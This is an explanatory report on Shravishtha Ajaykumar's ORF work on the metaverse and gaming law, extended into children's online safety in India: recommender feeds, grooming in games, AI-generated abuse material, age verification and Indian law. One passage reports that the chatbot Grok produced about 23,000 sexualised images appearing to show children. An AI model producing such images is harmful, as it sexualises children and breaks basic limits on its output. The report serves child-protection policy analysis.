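# Shravishtha Ajaykumar on AI and children's online safety in India

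## Who is Shravishtha Ajaykumar, and what has she written about children online?

Shravishtha Ajaykumar is a policy researcher who writes on security and emerging technology at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank that hosts the Raisina Dialogue, a yearly conference on foreign policy. As of mid-2026, she was an Associate Fellow in ORF's Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology.

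According to her Observer Research Foundation (ORF) profile, Ajaykumar works mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security and its overlap with geospatial technology, AI, data and cybersecurity. Before joining ORF, she co-headed the Centre for Knowledge Sovereignty, where she worked on policy advocacy and cybersecurity events. She is also a director of Isenex Consulting and has written a book on the sociology of clothing.

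Shravishtha Ajaykumar discusses children online in work on other subjects, chiefly *Crime and Punishment in the Metaverse* (2023) and *Building a Regulatory Framework for Online Gaming in India* (2026), which she co-edited with Awasthi. Two of her earlier articles touch on related subjects. Child protection is not among her stated fields, and searches in English and Hindi under her name, for work on children, online safety, gaming, deepfakes and chatbots, found no piece mainly about children.

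| Date | Title | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2022 | "Gender-Based Violence in Private Online Spaces" | ORF article | She later cites it on online violence against vulnerable minorities |
| 28 September 2022 | "Democratising the Internet" | ORF article | She later cites it on the EU's rules for large platforms |
| 26 December 2023 | "Crime and Punishment in the Metaverse: A Primer" | ORF Issue Brief 681, sole author | User safety in virtual worlds, with a few passages on minors |
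| 4 May 2024 | Hindi version of the same brief | Published by ORF under her name | As above |
| 27 March 2026 | "Building a Regulatory Framework for Online Gaming in India" | ORF Special Report 300, edited with Soumya Awasthi | India's 2025 gaming law; the editors' note mentions adolescents and minors |

### The metaverse brief

The metaverse consists of shared, immersive virtual spaces where users act through avatars. In her 2023 brief, Ajaykumar asks what crimes and abuses these spaces make possible and which existing rules could help govern them. She argues that national laws offer a starting point, but that a space without borders needs its own internationally agreed rules.

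She borrows a four-stage forecast of the metaverse. In the first stage, virtual reality headsets supply sight and sound. Suits that simulate touch and movement follow in the second, and in the third, information goes directly to the brain through neural signals. By the fourth, users can no longer tell the virtual world from the physical one. She places the metaverse of 2023 in the first stage, with a few companies moving into the second, and wants rules in place before the later stages arrive. Nothing she cites shows that the last two are close, but her remarks about children do not depend on those stages because she is discussing games that children were already playing.

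Much of her concern is about data. Headsets can record things users do not choose to disclose, such as eye movements and small body movements, and she notes that Meta has patented ways of tracking them. She writes that users already give up private data in return for experiences shaped by algorithms. The most familiar example, though she does not use the term, is the recommender system, software that chooses which posts, videos, games or accounts a user sees next, usually by predicting engagement. She concentrates on machine learning inside games, which developers use to adjust difficulty and could also use to push players into spending money or handing over data. She describes this software as "large language models, more popularly known as machine learning", but a large language model is only one kind of machine learning, trained on text, and a system that adjusts a game's difficulty need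 not be one.

#### Avatars

The first area of user safety she discusses is the avatar, which can be anything from a static picture to a humanoid body and hides the person behind it. Someone can build an avatar that resembles another person and damage that person's reputation, and in a decentralised world no single court clearly has jurisdiction. Games make the problem harder because robbing or shooting another player is a normal part of play in some of them, so a rule against assault would have to distinguish attacks from legitimate moves. Some avatars also use machine learning and change with each encounter, which makes it hard to trace an act to the programmer.

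Ajaykumar proposes giving avatars legal personality. Each person would register one avatar, which the law would treat much like a company, as an entity separate from its owner. She expects this to make avatars answerable for what they do and to spare programmers blame for behaviour they did not program.

The comparison with companies is weaker than she allows. A company has assets that a court can seize and directors it can question. An avatar has neither unless its owner supplies them, and a separate legal personality might then shield the owner from a harassment victim's claims. Her use of a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson and colleagues is also questionable. She cites it when she extends the case for robot personhood to avatars, but Bryson and her colleagues argue against legal personality for artificial entities because such entities would be hard to hold to account. Registration would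 also intrude on privacy, as she partly concedes when she writes that nobody can confirm a virtual identity without doing so.

She expects sexual harassment to worsen in the metaverse, and she counts stealing personal images to make deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos) as one form of it. People make deepfakes with generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt. A deepfake that sexualises a child is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which covers any depiction of the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI, whether or not it shows an identifiable child. As Bhandari points out in *Artificial Images, Real Harm*, offenders can produce it without directly abusing a child, which is why it strains laws written with photographs in mind.

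The Indian statute on sexual offences against children still uses the term "child pornography". Its definition, which CyberPeace quotes in *AI and Child Safety*, includes computer-generated images that viewers could not tell from a real child. Indian courts now prefer "child sexual exploitative and abuse material" (CSEAM), following a Supreme Court judgment of 23 September 2024. Ajaykumar's brief predates the judgment and does not discuss this material under any name. It does discuss online harassment in general, and she thinks the law already covers most of it, including deepfakes. She expects national laws to have limited reach in the metaverse, however, so she thinks platforms must regulate too.

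#### Censorship

Ajaykumar's second area, censorship, covers two problems. In the first, governments or companies remove speech. She accepts that some content, such as medical misinformation, does harm, but she does not want governments to treat this as permission to suppress whatever offends them. The second is what she calls peer-enforced censorship, in which users silence one another through abuse, from insults and trolling to doxing (publishing someone's private information) and virtual assault.

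She does not think one rule can cover all of this content. Political speech and misinformation would need international agreement on what counts as dissent, while games, social media and images would need guidelines specific to each platform. She also wants regulators to find responses that do not always end in a ban, and she thinks users should be free to choose how they present themselves, including in matters of sexuality, which many states censor.

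She uses the Proteus effect, a finding that people's behaviour shifts to fit their avatar, to explain why abuse in an immersive world is serious. The 2009 study she cites examined how users act in the virtual world and afterwards, but it did not measure how badly abuse hurts them, so it supports only part of her point.

#### Decentralised finance

The third area is decentralised finance (DeFi), in which people trade assets without a bank on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Ajaykumar sees games as a preview of DeFi. She puts the market for "skins", the outfits and looks that players buy for their avatars, at an estimated $40 billion in 2022, and reports that one buyer paid $450,000 for virtual land beside a celebrity's plot. Platforms deliberately keep such land scarce, which raises its price, and no regulator supervises the sales. This exposes buyers to fraud such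 as "rug-pulling", where a seller inflates the price of an asset and shuts the project down once people have paid.

She also describes games that pay people to play. One of them, Axie Infinity, grew from 30,000 players to a million in a few months. She dates this growth to between April and August 2022, which must be wrong, because the newspaper article she cites for it appeared in August 2021.

Ownership is another problem. Someone who buys a non-fungible token (NFT), a blockchain record of ownership of a digital item, does not automatically acquire the intellectual property in that item, and the seller may never have had the right to offer it. Her example is the dispute over a seller who made NFTs of Hermès handbags without the company's permission. She wants consumer protection and property law to cover such purchases. This part of the brief deals with spending inside games but does not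 mention minors.

#### Existing rules and the proposed directive

Her survey of the law is brief. For the European Union, she cites the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which she credits with new protections for minors and limits on storing data for targeted advertising. She also cites the AI Act, then in draft, which proposed restricting manipulative techniques and systems that exploit vulnerable groups. She reports that Japan had set up an office for Web 3.0 policy, the United Kingdom had said its online safety law would apply to the metaverse, and the United States was relying on existing consumer and intellectual property law. She calls the Digital Services Act a draft and the British law a bill, though both had become law by the time her survey was published.

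She begins her discussion of India with the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the Indian Penal Code of 1860. She suggests extending provisions that already cover phishing to rug-pulling and the theft of avatars. She considers India's cyber laws more comprehensive than those of many countries with similar numbers of users, but her source is a 2011 book chapter on crime in virtual worlds, which is weak evidence about the position in 2023. The Information Technology Act also governs intermediaries, which are services that host or carry other people's content, such as social media platforms, but she does not discuss their duties. She mentions the penalties in the data protection act of 2023 but not its clauses on children.

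Ajaykumar calls for a directive specific to the metaverse but does not draft one. It would rest on open governance, human rights, and accountability to the public instead of to any one nation. She then gives six matters for lawmakers to consider:

- a separate legal personality for avatars
- rights for avatars like those of a company
- data protection that extends to involuntary movements as well as fingerprints and faces
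- a protocol for protecting human rights, perhaps under a new policing body
- ethical guidelines on matters such as addiction and biased outcomes
- defence against attacks on state infrastructure

She suggests a monitoring entity at the United Nations or a new independent organisation to oversee all this. Elsewhere she suggests a wing of Interpol that would answer to no single government. AI could run parts of the system, though she warns that its decisions may reproduce biases in the internet data they are based on. The scheme leaves a gap in enforcement, because Interpol cannot make arrests and works through the police forces of its member states. A wing of it would still depend on the national jurisdictions that she considers inadequate.

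#### Where minors appear

Ajaykumar discusses children in three places in the brief. Early on, she observes that most of the metaverse is on gaming platforms such as Roblox and Sandbox, which appeal to a younger audience, and that minors there need protection from predatory companies as well as predatory users. In the discussion of censorship, she mentions sex offenders who use virtual reality to find vulnerable players, and asks for platform guidelines that protect minors and minority communities. This conduct can lead to grooming (building a child's trust in order to abuse or exploit the child), though she does not use the word. Finally, she describes the EU's protections for minors, which she thinks a future metaverse law could adopt.

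She lists six matters for lawmakers, none of which mentions children. The ethical guidelines could cover them, since these are meant to give priority to "vulnerable sections of society", but her list of vulnerable classes includes gender, race and caste minorities and leaves out age.

### The online gaming report

By 2026 she had moved from writing about virtual worlds in general to Indian gaming law. In August 2025 Parliament passed the *Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*, which bans online games played for money and lists protecting "youth and vulnerable populations" among its purposes. The Act came into force on 1 May 2026, according to *Gaming the Constitution*, an article on the legal site Mondaq. That was about five weeks after ORF published the report.

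In their joint editors' note, Awasthi and Ajaykumar support regulating the industry without suppressing it. They single out adolescents as especially at risk of addiction and poor mental health, and they point to countries that limit minors' gaming hours or require players to verify their identity. Identity checks are one form of age verification, which means checking a user's age against evidence such as an identity document rather than asking the user or estimating age from a face or behaviour. The note is not mainly about children, though, and the editors report that around 80 percent of gamers worldwide are adults.

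The editors write that around 450 million Indians together lose nearly 20,000 crore rupees (200 billion rupees) a year on real-money games. The government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) gives the same number of people but describes them only as "affected" by such platforms, and it puts losses above 20,000 crore without giving a period. Taken literally, the editors' version would mean that the equivalent of nearly four in five of India's 568 million gamers lose money, at an average of about 440 rupees each a year.

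According to the editors' note, Ajaykumar's own chapter discusses concerns among industry stakeholders and regulatory experts that state agencies could misuse the current rules. The note has only one sentence on the chapter, and it doesn't make clear whether she shares those concerns. Either way, the industry had reason to be alarmed. *From Boom to Ban*, an academic article on the Act, describes the ban as a major regulatory shock to companies and employment.

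Other contributors to the report write more directly about minors. Virag Gupta includes protecting them in his proposals for coordinated regulation by the central and state governments, and Devhuti Bakshi writes about offshore betting operators who target them. Ajaykumar's colleague Basu Chandola wrote a separate ORF study of the industry, *Harnessing the Potential of Online Gaming in India*.

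## How do AI-driven platforms, games and image generators put children at risk?

In her metaverse brief, Ajaykumar warns that both companies and other users may prey on minors, but she spends only a few sentences on how either harms a child. Later research fills in much of what she leaves out. It covers feeds that choose what children see next, games that put them in contact with strangers and sell them things, and image generators that offenders use to sexualise real children. Of these, she says the most about games, less about feeds, and nothing about sexual images of children.

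### Recommender systems

Ajaykumar never discusses what a recommender system shows to a child. She comes closest when she says that platforms like Reddit have been linked to radicalising users and drawing them into crime, online and offline. She cites a study by Klein and colleagues (2019), who compared people who went on to post in Reddit's conspiracy theory forum with similar users who never did. They found early differences in where the two groups posted and how they wrote. The study does not show what Ajaykumar says, because it did not examine crime or test whether Reddit's software had steered anyone towards the forum.

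Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, explains the mechanism much more fully in *Recommender Systems* (2026). A platform starts with signals about a user, such as what they click and share, how long they spend on a post, their age and location, and sometimes what they browse elsewhere. It uses machine learning to predict from these signals how likely the user is to engage with each post, then uses the predictions to score and rank the posts. What the user does next supplies new signals, and the process repeats.

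Engagement is a poor guide to what people want, however. Suppose a 14-year-old stops on a video about extreme dieting because it upsets her. The software counts the long pause as interest and ranks similar videos higher. This gives her more of them to pause on, and her feed can narrow within an evening without anyone at the company intending it. The eSafety Commissioner describes a real case of this kind, in which people who engage with recovery content get recommendations for videos that promote disordered eating or document a relapse. Some of these people may find the relapse videos helpful, but the software lacks the context to identify them. A run of videos may also do harm that no single one would.

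The same software also suggests friends and followers, which can put children in touch with dangerous adults. The Commissioner cites a February 2026 article in *The Atlantic* for this risk, about internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

Baker, Ging and Brandt Andreasen (2024), whose work the Commissioner also cites, set up ten accounts on blank phones, five on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts, and recorded what the platforms recommended. Every account that posed as a boy or young man received anti-feminist or other extremist videos within 23 minutes, even if it had not looked for any. Accounts that watched such videos then received more of them. After about 400 videos, or two to three hours of viewing, toxic material made up 76 percent of recommendations on TikTok and 78 percent on YouTube Shorts.

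This is good evidence of what the platforms show users, but weaker evidence of how it affects boys. The researchers' accounts kept playing this content, whereas a real teenager might scroll past it. The Commissioner's research found that boys and young men often view the content more critically than adults assume, and many said it made them uncomfortable. People who want extreme material can also find it regardless of how a platform ranks posts.

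Evidence on wellbeing is even more tentative. Infinite scroll and autoplay encourage long sessions. In a 2023 survey by Australia's Black Dog Institute, half of young people said screens were taking time away from other activities. Of those who used a device before bed, 45 percent went to sleep later than they wanted. The Commissioner says only that some evidence associates passive use with more mental health symptoms. This association could also arise because unhappy teenagers scroll more.

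Very little of this research is Indian. Bar and Bench's *Regulating children's social media use in India* notes that much of the work linking heavy use to anxiety and depression comes from Western populations, and that large long-term studies of Indian children are scarce. Indian surveys do show wide exposure. The consultancy Space2Grow found that 92 percent of children in its study used social media (Saha, 2025, *Space2Grow Releases 'Digital Safety of Children' Report; Aims For Safer Online Spaces*). That figure does not measure how many of them were harmed, or show how feeds behave in Hindi or Tamil, where moderation may be weaker than in English.

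### Online games

Ajaykumar makes a stronger case about games. She names Sandbox and Roblox, where users play games built by other users, as platforms that appeal to minors. She also mentions sex offenders who use virtual reality to find vulnerable players. She predicts that without ethical guidelines and regulation, companies will inevitably use machine learning to push players into spending money and giving up data.

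Ajaykumar moves quickly from the presence of children to the harm they suffer. *Online Gaming and Risks to Children*, by WeProtect Global Alliance, an international coalition against online child sexual abuse, distinguishes risks from harms. A risk is a feature or condition that makes children vulnerable, such as unmoderated voice chat or spending that resembles gambling. A harm is what may follow, such as grooming that leads to sexual exploitation. The alliance also describes games as places where children create, cooperate and find friends, so a large young audience is not in itself a sign of danger.

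#### Contact with strangers

Games suit groomers because talking to strangers is a normal part of play. An adult can join a child's team, offer help or gifts of in-game currency, and learn the child's age and worries from ordinary conversation. The adult then suggests moving to a private messaging app, out of view of the game's moderators and often of parents who thought they were supervising a game. Requests for images, and threats to share them, tend to come after the move. Neither company sees the whole sequence, since the messaging app has no record of how the two met and the game has no record of what happened after the invitation.

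In its 2023 global threat assessment, WeProtect Global Alliance reported that conversations on social gaming platforms could become high-risk grooming within 19 seconds, and did so in 45 minutes on average. Those times come from cases where grooming occurred, so they don't measure how many children's conversations become grooming.

US police arrested at least two dozen people between 2018 and mid-2024 on accusations of abducting or abusing victims they had met or groomed on Roblox, according to a count by *Bloomberg Businessweek*. This supports Ajaykumar's concern about predatory users. The number is small compared with the tens of millions who play each day, though arrests reflect only a fraction of abuse. Most of this contact takes place on ordinary phones, consoles and computers, so a child can face the risk she describes without using a headset.

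#### Spending

Her warning about predatory companies holds up well, though for a different reason than she gives. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $20 million settlement with the company behind *Genshin Impact*, a game popular with children. The FTC alleged that the company had misled players about their chances of winning rare prizes from loot boxes, which are paid bundles with random contents. Players bought them through several layers of virtual currency, which hid the real price. The FTC had earlier obtained $245 million from Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, over button layouts that led players of all ages to make unintended purchases.

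Games can use confusing prices and badly placed buttons without AI, and the best-documented cases do not depend on it. Machine learning could make such tactics more effective by predicting which players will pay and when. Ajaykumar's claim that exploitative machine learning is inevitable is poorly supported. She cites an article there about the failings of software that tries to read emotions from faces, which is not evidence about how games set prices.

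The available Indian figures are hard to interpret. The Wire's *AI and Online Gaming* reports a Space2Grow finding that 54 percent of children had experienced risks on gaming platforms, with grooming and cyberstalking among the main concerns. Saha's article says that 43 percent of the children in Space2Grow's study used gaming platforms. If both figures come from the same survey, the 54 percent must be a share of the children who play, which would be about 23 percent of the whole sample (0.54 × 0.43). "Risks" could also cover anything from an unwanted message to attempted exploitation. Space2Grow's *Digital Safety of Children* includes the views of parents, teachers and police as well as children, so it is useful for understanding how adults see the problem. A national estimate of grooming in games would need a representative sample and narrower questions.

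### AI-generated abuse material

Ajaykumar's only relevant remark here is about stealing people's images for deepfakes, and it does not mention children. Two months before her brief appeared, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, had already reported nearly 3,000 criminal AI-generated images on a single dark web forum.

Her description is right that the offender takes a real person's picture, which is one part of the harm. Aoukar, Maddox and Apple (2026), in *Generative AI a new threat for online child sexual exploitation and abuse*, describe a case from North Carolina in which an offender used AI to make explicit images from old photographs. One photograph showed a girl on her first day of school, smiling with other 15-year-olds as they waited for the bus. A US court convicted him of producing, transporting and possessing CSAM. The girl did not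 have to meet him online, send him anything or make any mistake, so advice to children about online behaviour would not have protected her.

Victims of earlier abuse can suffer again when offenders make new images of them. Bhandari adds that victims may live with the fear that people will keep viewing or recreating the material indefinitely. She also argues that artificial material normalises abuse and may encourage people to seek out images of real children. This is plausible but hard to test, because researchers cannot ethically run the necessary experiment and studies of convicted offenders leave out everyone the police have not caught. AI-generated CSAM that shows a real child can be considered harmful even if this argument is wrong.

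The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) draws mainly on the work of the charity's own analysts. In January 2026 the foundation announced that its analysts had found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. They placed 65 percent of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law. The two counts are more informative than the percentage increase, which exceeds 26,000 percent only because the 2024 figure was so small. Both counts include only what the analysts found, so they are minimums rather than estimates of how much exists. Across all types of child sexual abuse material, the foundation confirmed 312,030 reports in 2025, up 7 percent from 291,273 in 2024.

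Mainstream services as well as hidden forums have contributed to the problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 images made around the start of 2026 by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. From this sample, it estimated that in 11 days Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Some of these may fall short of the legal definition of CSAM.

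Investigators have to work out whether each realistic image shows a real child who needs rescuing. Searching for a child who does not exist takes police time away from real victims, and police may also dismiss a photograph of real abuse as artificial. Bhandari describes both overwhelmed systems and real victims who become harder to find. She reports that the CyberTipline, the main US channel for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation, received 21.3 million reports in 2025. That total covers every kind of suspected exploitation, and only part of it involves AI.

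### What the 1,325 percent rise measures

Indian coverage repeatedly cites a 1,325 percent increase in AI-generated sexual abuse material. Outlook India's *AI India Impact Summit* quotes a speaker who attributed the figure to research by Childlight, a child safety institute based at the University of Edinburgh, and said the increase occurred "over the past year". The Wire connects the same percentage to South Asia and Western Europe. Neither description matches the original counts, which are worldwide and compare 2023 with 2024.

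The counts come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that runs the CyberTipline. It received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and about 67,000 in 2024:

(67,000 − 4,700) ÷ 4,700 = 13.255, or about 1,325 percent

NCMEC received about 14 times as many reports involving generative AI in 2024 as in 2023. They made up about 0.3 percent of the 20.5 million reports of all kinds it received in 2024.

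One report to NCMEC can contain many files, several reports can concern the same file, and the category includes attempts to misuse AI as well as finished images, so the number of reports does not equal the number of images, victims or offenders. NCMEC only began tracking the category in 2023, when few companies were looking for such material, so some of the rise reflects better detection. Some of it almost certainly reflects more abuse too, since image generators became cheaper and more realistic over the same period, but the counts alone do not show how much each contributed.

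*Bloomberg* reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, and that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found the suspected material while scanning data it had gathered to train AI. The fifteenfold increase from 67,000 reports in 2024 therefore mostly reflects one company's checks on its training data rather than a rise in AI-generated abuse.

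Childlight estimates that 300 million children a year experience technology-facilitated abuse or exploitation. The estimate is based on surveys that asked people about their own experiences, and it covers conduct such as unwanted sexual requests and the sharing of images without consent, most of which needs no AI. It measures how many children are affected, while the 1,325 percent figure measures growth in reports, so the two can't be combined to find out how many children AI has harmed.

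In February 2026, UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol estimated from a survey that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The 11 countries included Pakistan but not India.

India has no comparable figure. The Wire puts the number of CSAM cases linked to the country in 2024 at more than 2.25 million. These are probably CyberTipline reports, of which India had about 8.9 million in 2023. If so, the drop doesn't show that abuse fell by three quarters, because NCMEC had begun to let companies bundle duplicate reports about the same viral material, which cut its worldwide total sharply.

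Police figures leave out cases that police do not register. The Week's *Children's online safety is about more than just screen time* (2026) cites the National Crime Records Bureau, which recorded only 1,823 cybercrimes against children in India in 2022. According to Outlook India, research by Childlight (2026) found that young Indians consider AI powerful and useful but "not safe by default", which is evidence of their opinions and not of how often they are abused.

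## What safeguards would protect children in India, and what does the law already require?

Ajaykumar has not published a plan for protecting children in India. Her relevant proposals are scattered through the metaverse brief, which she addressed mainly to international regulators, and through the editors' note she wrote with Awasthi. She usually names who should act but rarely explains what would happen to a company that refused.

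| Safeguard | Who would act | Enforcement she describes | Closest Indian law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for each platform that protect minors | Platforms | None | Intermediary rules of 2021; codes of practice under the gaming law |
| EU-style limits on illegal content and on data stored for advertising | Lawmakers and platforms | None specific to minors | Section 9 of the data protection act, not yet in force |
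| Ethical guidelines on addiction and manipulative software | Governments and industry alliances | Regular updates to best practice | A ban on data processing that harms a child's well-being, not yet in force |
| One registered avatar per person | Platforms | Penalties on the avatar | None |
| Parental awareness and digital literacy (with Awasthi) | Governments, companies and civil society | None | No general duty on platforms |

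India passed its data protection act four months before her brief appeared and its gaming act seven months before the ORF report, so neither publication could have influenced the corresponding law.

### Age verification and children's data

Ajaykumar does not explicitly call for age verification, though her avatar register would need some kind of identity check. Awasthi and Ajaykumar cite foreign gaming rules with apparent approval but do not ask India to copy them. One of their examples, South Korea, had abolished its night-time gaming ban for under-16s four years before they wrote.

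The main Indian law protecting children's data is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023. Section 9 requires a company to obtain verifiable consent from a parent before it processes a child's personal data. It also bans tracking children, monitoring their behaviour and targeting advertising at them. A company that breaks these rules risks a penalty of up to 200 crore rupees (2 billion rupees). The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child. By comparison, IAPP's *Scroll, swipe, shield* notes that EU countries can set the age for consent between 13 and 16, and that the main US law covers only children under 13.

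None of this binds companies yet. The government published the Act's rules in November 2025, to take effect in stages. The provisions that set up the Data Protection Board took effect immediately, and those on registering consent managers, which handle permissions on a user's behalf, followed a year later. Section 9 and the rules on parental consent are scheduled to take effect in May 2027, and until then children in India have no enforceable right under the Act to a feed that doesn't track them.

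The tracking ban could eventually do more for children than the EU protections Ajaykumar admires. The EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from showing minors advertising based on profiling. India's ban also covers behavioural monitoring, which seems to include a recommender system that ranks videos by how long a child watched the last one. But the Indian Act does not define behavioural monitoring, so the Board or a court will have to decide. The rules allow monitoring where a company needs it to keep harmful material away from children.

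India's 2023 data protection Act covers any digital data about an identifiable person, so it would include eye movements that a company had linked to a child's account. This makes Ajaykumar's worry about headsets that record involuntary movements less serious for India than she suggests. She writes that existing data protection laws mostly cover fixed traits such as fingerprints.

#### A child on her mother's phone

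The rules are less demanding than IAPP's reading of section 9, which is that it requires age verification. In the rules' worked examples, a child or parent first tells the company that the user is a child. The company must then check that the person giving consent is an identifiable adult, but not that this adult is the child's parent. It can rely on identity details it already holds, or accept details or a digital token from an authorised source such as DigiLocker, the government's online document wallet.

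Suppose a ten-year-old plays a game on her mother's phone while her mother is logged in. The company sees an adult's account. Even if it has verified the account with a genuine identity document, that check confirmed who opened the account, not who is using the phone, so nothing prompts the company to ask for parental consent. It can keep tracking the girl and showing her targeted advertising, and adults can contact her if the account allows chat.

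If she opens her own account instead, she can enter a false birth date. If she gives her real one, the company asks for a parent's consent. A weak check might send a code to her mother's number, on the same phone the girl is using. A DigiLocker token is harder to get, unless that app is also unlocked. An older cousin, or a groomer claiming to be her father, could also give consent.

Families in India commonly share devices. According to Outlook Business' *Enakshi Ganguly*, 85.5 percent of Indian households own at least one smartphone, which several people may share. Deccan Herald's *Safe systems* identifies shared family devices as a route to pornography and gambling advertisements.

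*Inside Roblox's age-verification push and its impact on child safety* (Panda, 2026) reports that Roblox introduced age checks for chat in India on 14 January 2026. Its facial checks estimate a user's age, so they are not strictly age verification. A face scan would probably catch the girl if she tried to turn on chat herself, but not if her mother had already passed the scan. In a submission to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, Roblox acknowledged that people get round its rules by sharing devices or borrowing accounts. It looks for patterns of play that do not match the recorded age and may then ask for another check. This is a sensible response to shared phones, but it identifies children by monitoring their behaviour. India's rules permit such monitoring only as far as a company needs it to confirm that a user is not a child.

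#### Privacy, access and the replies

Age verification affects adults as well, because a service cannot identify children without checking everyone. The Indian digital rights group SFLC.in warns in its *Statement on Age Gating* that checks can involve phone numbers, home addresses and biometric data. Storing this data creates a new target for thieves. *Regulating Childhood*, by the legal think tank Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, adds that linking social media to government identity documents could get children used to surveillance from an early age. It also argues that a narrow debate about privacy distracts from how platforms shape children's attention.

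Children may also lose access to things they need. Tech Policy Press' *Parental Consent Is a Conundrum for Online Child Safety* examines the limits of India's reliance on parents. A 17-year-old who wants to join a support forum about violence at home would need permission from a parent in that home. Parents who don't have identity documents to hand, or who struggle with apps, may find it easier to refuse or to let the child use their account.

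Supporters of restrictions reply that the harm to children is serious enough to justify these drawbacks. In The Federal's *Will India ban social media for children?*, the psychiatrist Sameer Parikh argues that children's well-being must come first. Apte (2026), in *Graded social media limits protect, not punish, Indian children*, argues that critics of a proposed ban in Karnataka understate the problem of addictive design and mistake the central government's graded approach for prohibition. Neither argument addresses shared phones, on which an age check cannot protect a child it fails to identify.

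A better answer to the privacy objection is to collect less data. The Wire pairs strong age verification with data minimisation, or keeping only the data a service needs. A token could confirm that someone is over 18 without giving the company a name or birth date, and the Indian rules already allow tokens. This would reduce the risk from stolen data, but it would not help a teenager whose parents refuse consent.

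Children will also try to get round any check. *Indian teens roll their eyes at talk of social media ban* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that teenagers in Delhi were discussing workarounds before India had a ban. Australia has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts since December 2025. The University of Southampton's *Is a Social Media Ban for Under 16s a Panacea* cites research in which 85 percent of under-16s there still used the platforms. Many had got past a request to type in their age, so this is stronger evidence against weak checks than against careful ones.

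On 6 March 2026, Karnataka announced plans to restrict social media for children under 16, and Andhra Pradesh for those under 13. The Indian Express' *Social media ban for children may be intrusive and hard to enforce* questions whether states have the power to impose such limits, because the central government is normally responsible for communications. Different age limits in neighbouring states would also force platforms to work out where each child lives.

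### Duties on platforms and games

Ajaykumar wants platform-specific guidelines for protecting minors. India's main rules apply to intermediaries in general, including social networks, messaging apps and many games with user content. Under the Information Technology Act, an intermediary is not normally liable for what its users post. To keep that protection under the 2021 rules, it must tell users not to post material that is harmful to children, run a complaints system and remove unlawful content when a court or the government orders it to. An intermediary that fails to do this can be held liable for the content.

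This is stronger enforcement than anything in Ajaykumar's brief, but most of it begins after someone has posted the material. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also "endeavour" to find child sexual abuse material with automated tools, which is weaker than an outright duty. Nearly 89 percent of young Indians polled by Childlight wanted the law to require companies to detect and remove harmful content.

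The government tightened the rules on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. The changes cover realistic audio, images and video made or altered with a computer. A service that offers tools for making such content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed a record of its origin. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. The government also cut the deadline for obeying a removal order from 36 hours to three, and the deadline for acting on a complaint about intimate images from 24 hours to two.

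Labels do little against AI-generated CSAM, which is illegal with or without one. A more important part of the amendment requires companies that offer image generators to take reasonable technical measures to stop people from using them to make this material. This is a form of safety by design, in which a company builds in protections before release instead of adding them after harm is reported. Two and a half months before the amendment, The Dialogue's *Child Safety-by-Design for AI-Environments* (2025) had criticised Indian law for concentrating on takedowns and prosecutions. The new duty partly answers that criticism, but it cannot stop an offender who runs a freely downloaded model on a home computer, because no intermediary is involved.

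The rules do not require a platform to test how its recommender system affects children, or to stop unknown adults from messaging them. Criminal law covers some of the abuse that can result. The Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act, 2012 (POCSO) makes it a crime to contact a child repeatedly online with sexual intent, or to threaten a child with a real or fabricated sexual image. Police can therefore act against a groomer who blackmails a child with a deepfake, but the company that runs the game where they met has no matching duty to prevent the contact.

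#### What the gaming law changes

The 2025 gaming Act mainly covers games played for money. PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary Online Gaming Bill 2025* (2025) defines an online money game as one in which a user pays or stakes something expecting "monetary or other enrichment", whether the game depends on skill or chance. The Act bans these games for adults and children, along with advertising and payments for them, and the government can block services that continue. Anyone who offers such a game faces up to three years in prison.

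It is unclear how far the law covers loot boxes. Buying one resembles placing a stake, but the prize may have no value outside the game. If "other enrichment" includes a virtual costume, the law could cover many popular games. Otherwise, children can keep buying loot boxes in games legally classed as social.

Games without stakes remain legal, including those where children talk to strangers. Nishith Desai Associates' *Setting the Rules of the Game* reports that the government notified detailed rules on 22 April 2026, while a court challenge to the Act was still pending. The rules took effect alongside the Act and provide for an Online Gaming Authority. According to Majmudar & Partners' *India* (2026), the Authority will decide which titles are money games, keep a register of social games and e-sports, and issue binding codes of practice. A code on chat and spending by minors, backed by this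 regulator, would be very close to the guidelines Ajaykumar asks for.

Ajmal IAS Academy, a coaching site for civil service candidates, says permitted games must have age verification, time-limit warnings and parental controls. A coaching site is weak authority for a legal duty, and how much these tools protect children will depend on what the Authority accepts as adequate. The rules also require companies to store user data in India and keep it for a set period, according to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine. This creates a privacy problem for children, because it is in tension with the advice to collect and keep as little of their data as possible.

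### AI-generated abuse material

Ajaykumar makes no separate proposal for AI-generated CSAM. She thinks existing law covers most deepfakes. This is right for an altered photograph of a real child, because POCSO's definition includes images that have been "created, adapted, or modified" and appear to depict a child.

It is less clear whether the Act covers images that show no real child. The definition begins with sexually explicit conduct "involving a child", and the Act defines a child as a person under 18. A defence lawyer could argue that an invented figure is not a person, and that courts should read criminal laws narrowly. But the definition also includes computer-generated images "indistinguishable from an actual child", and those words would add very little if the image had to show an actual child.

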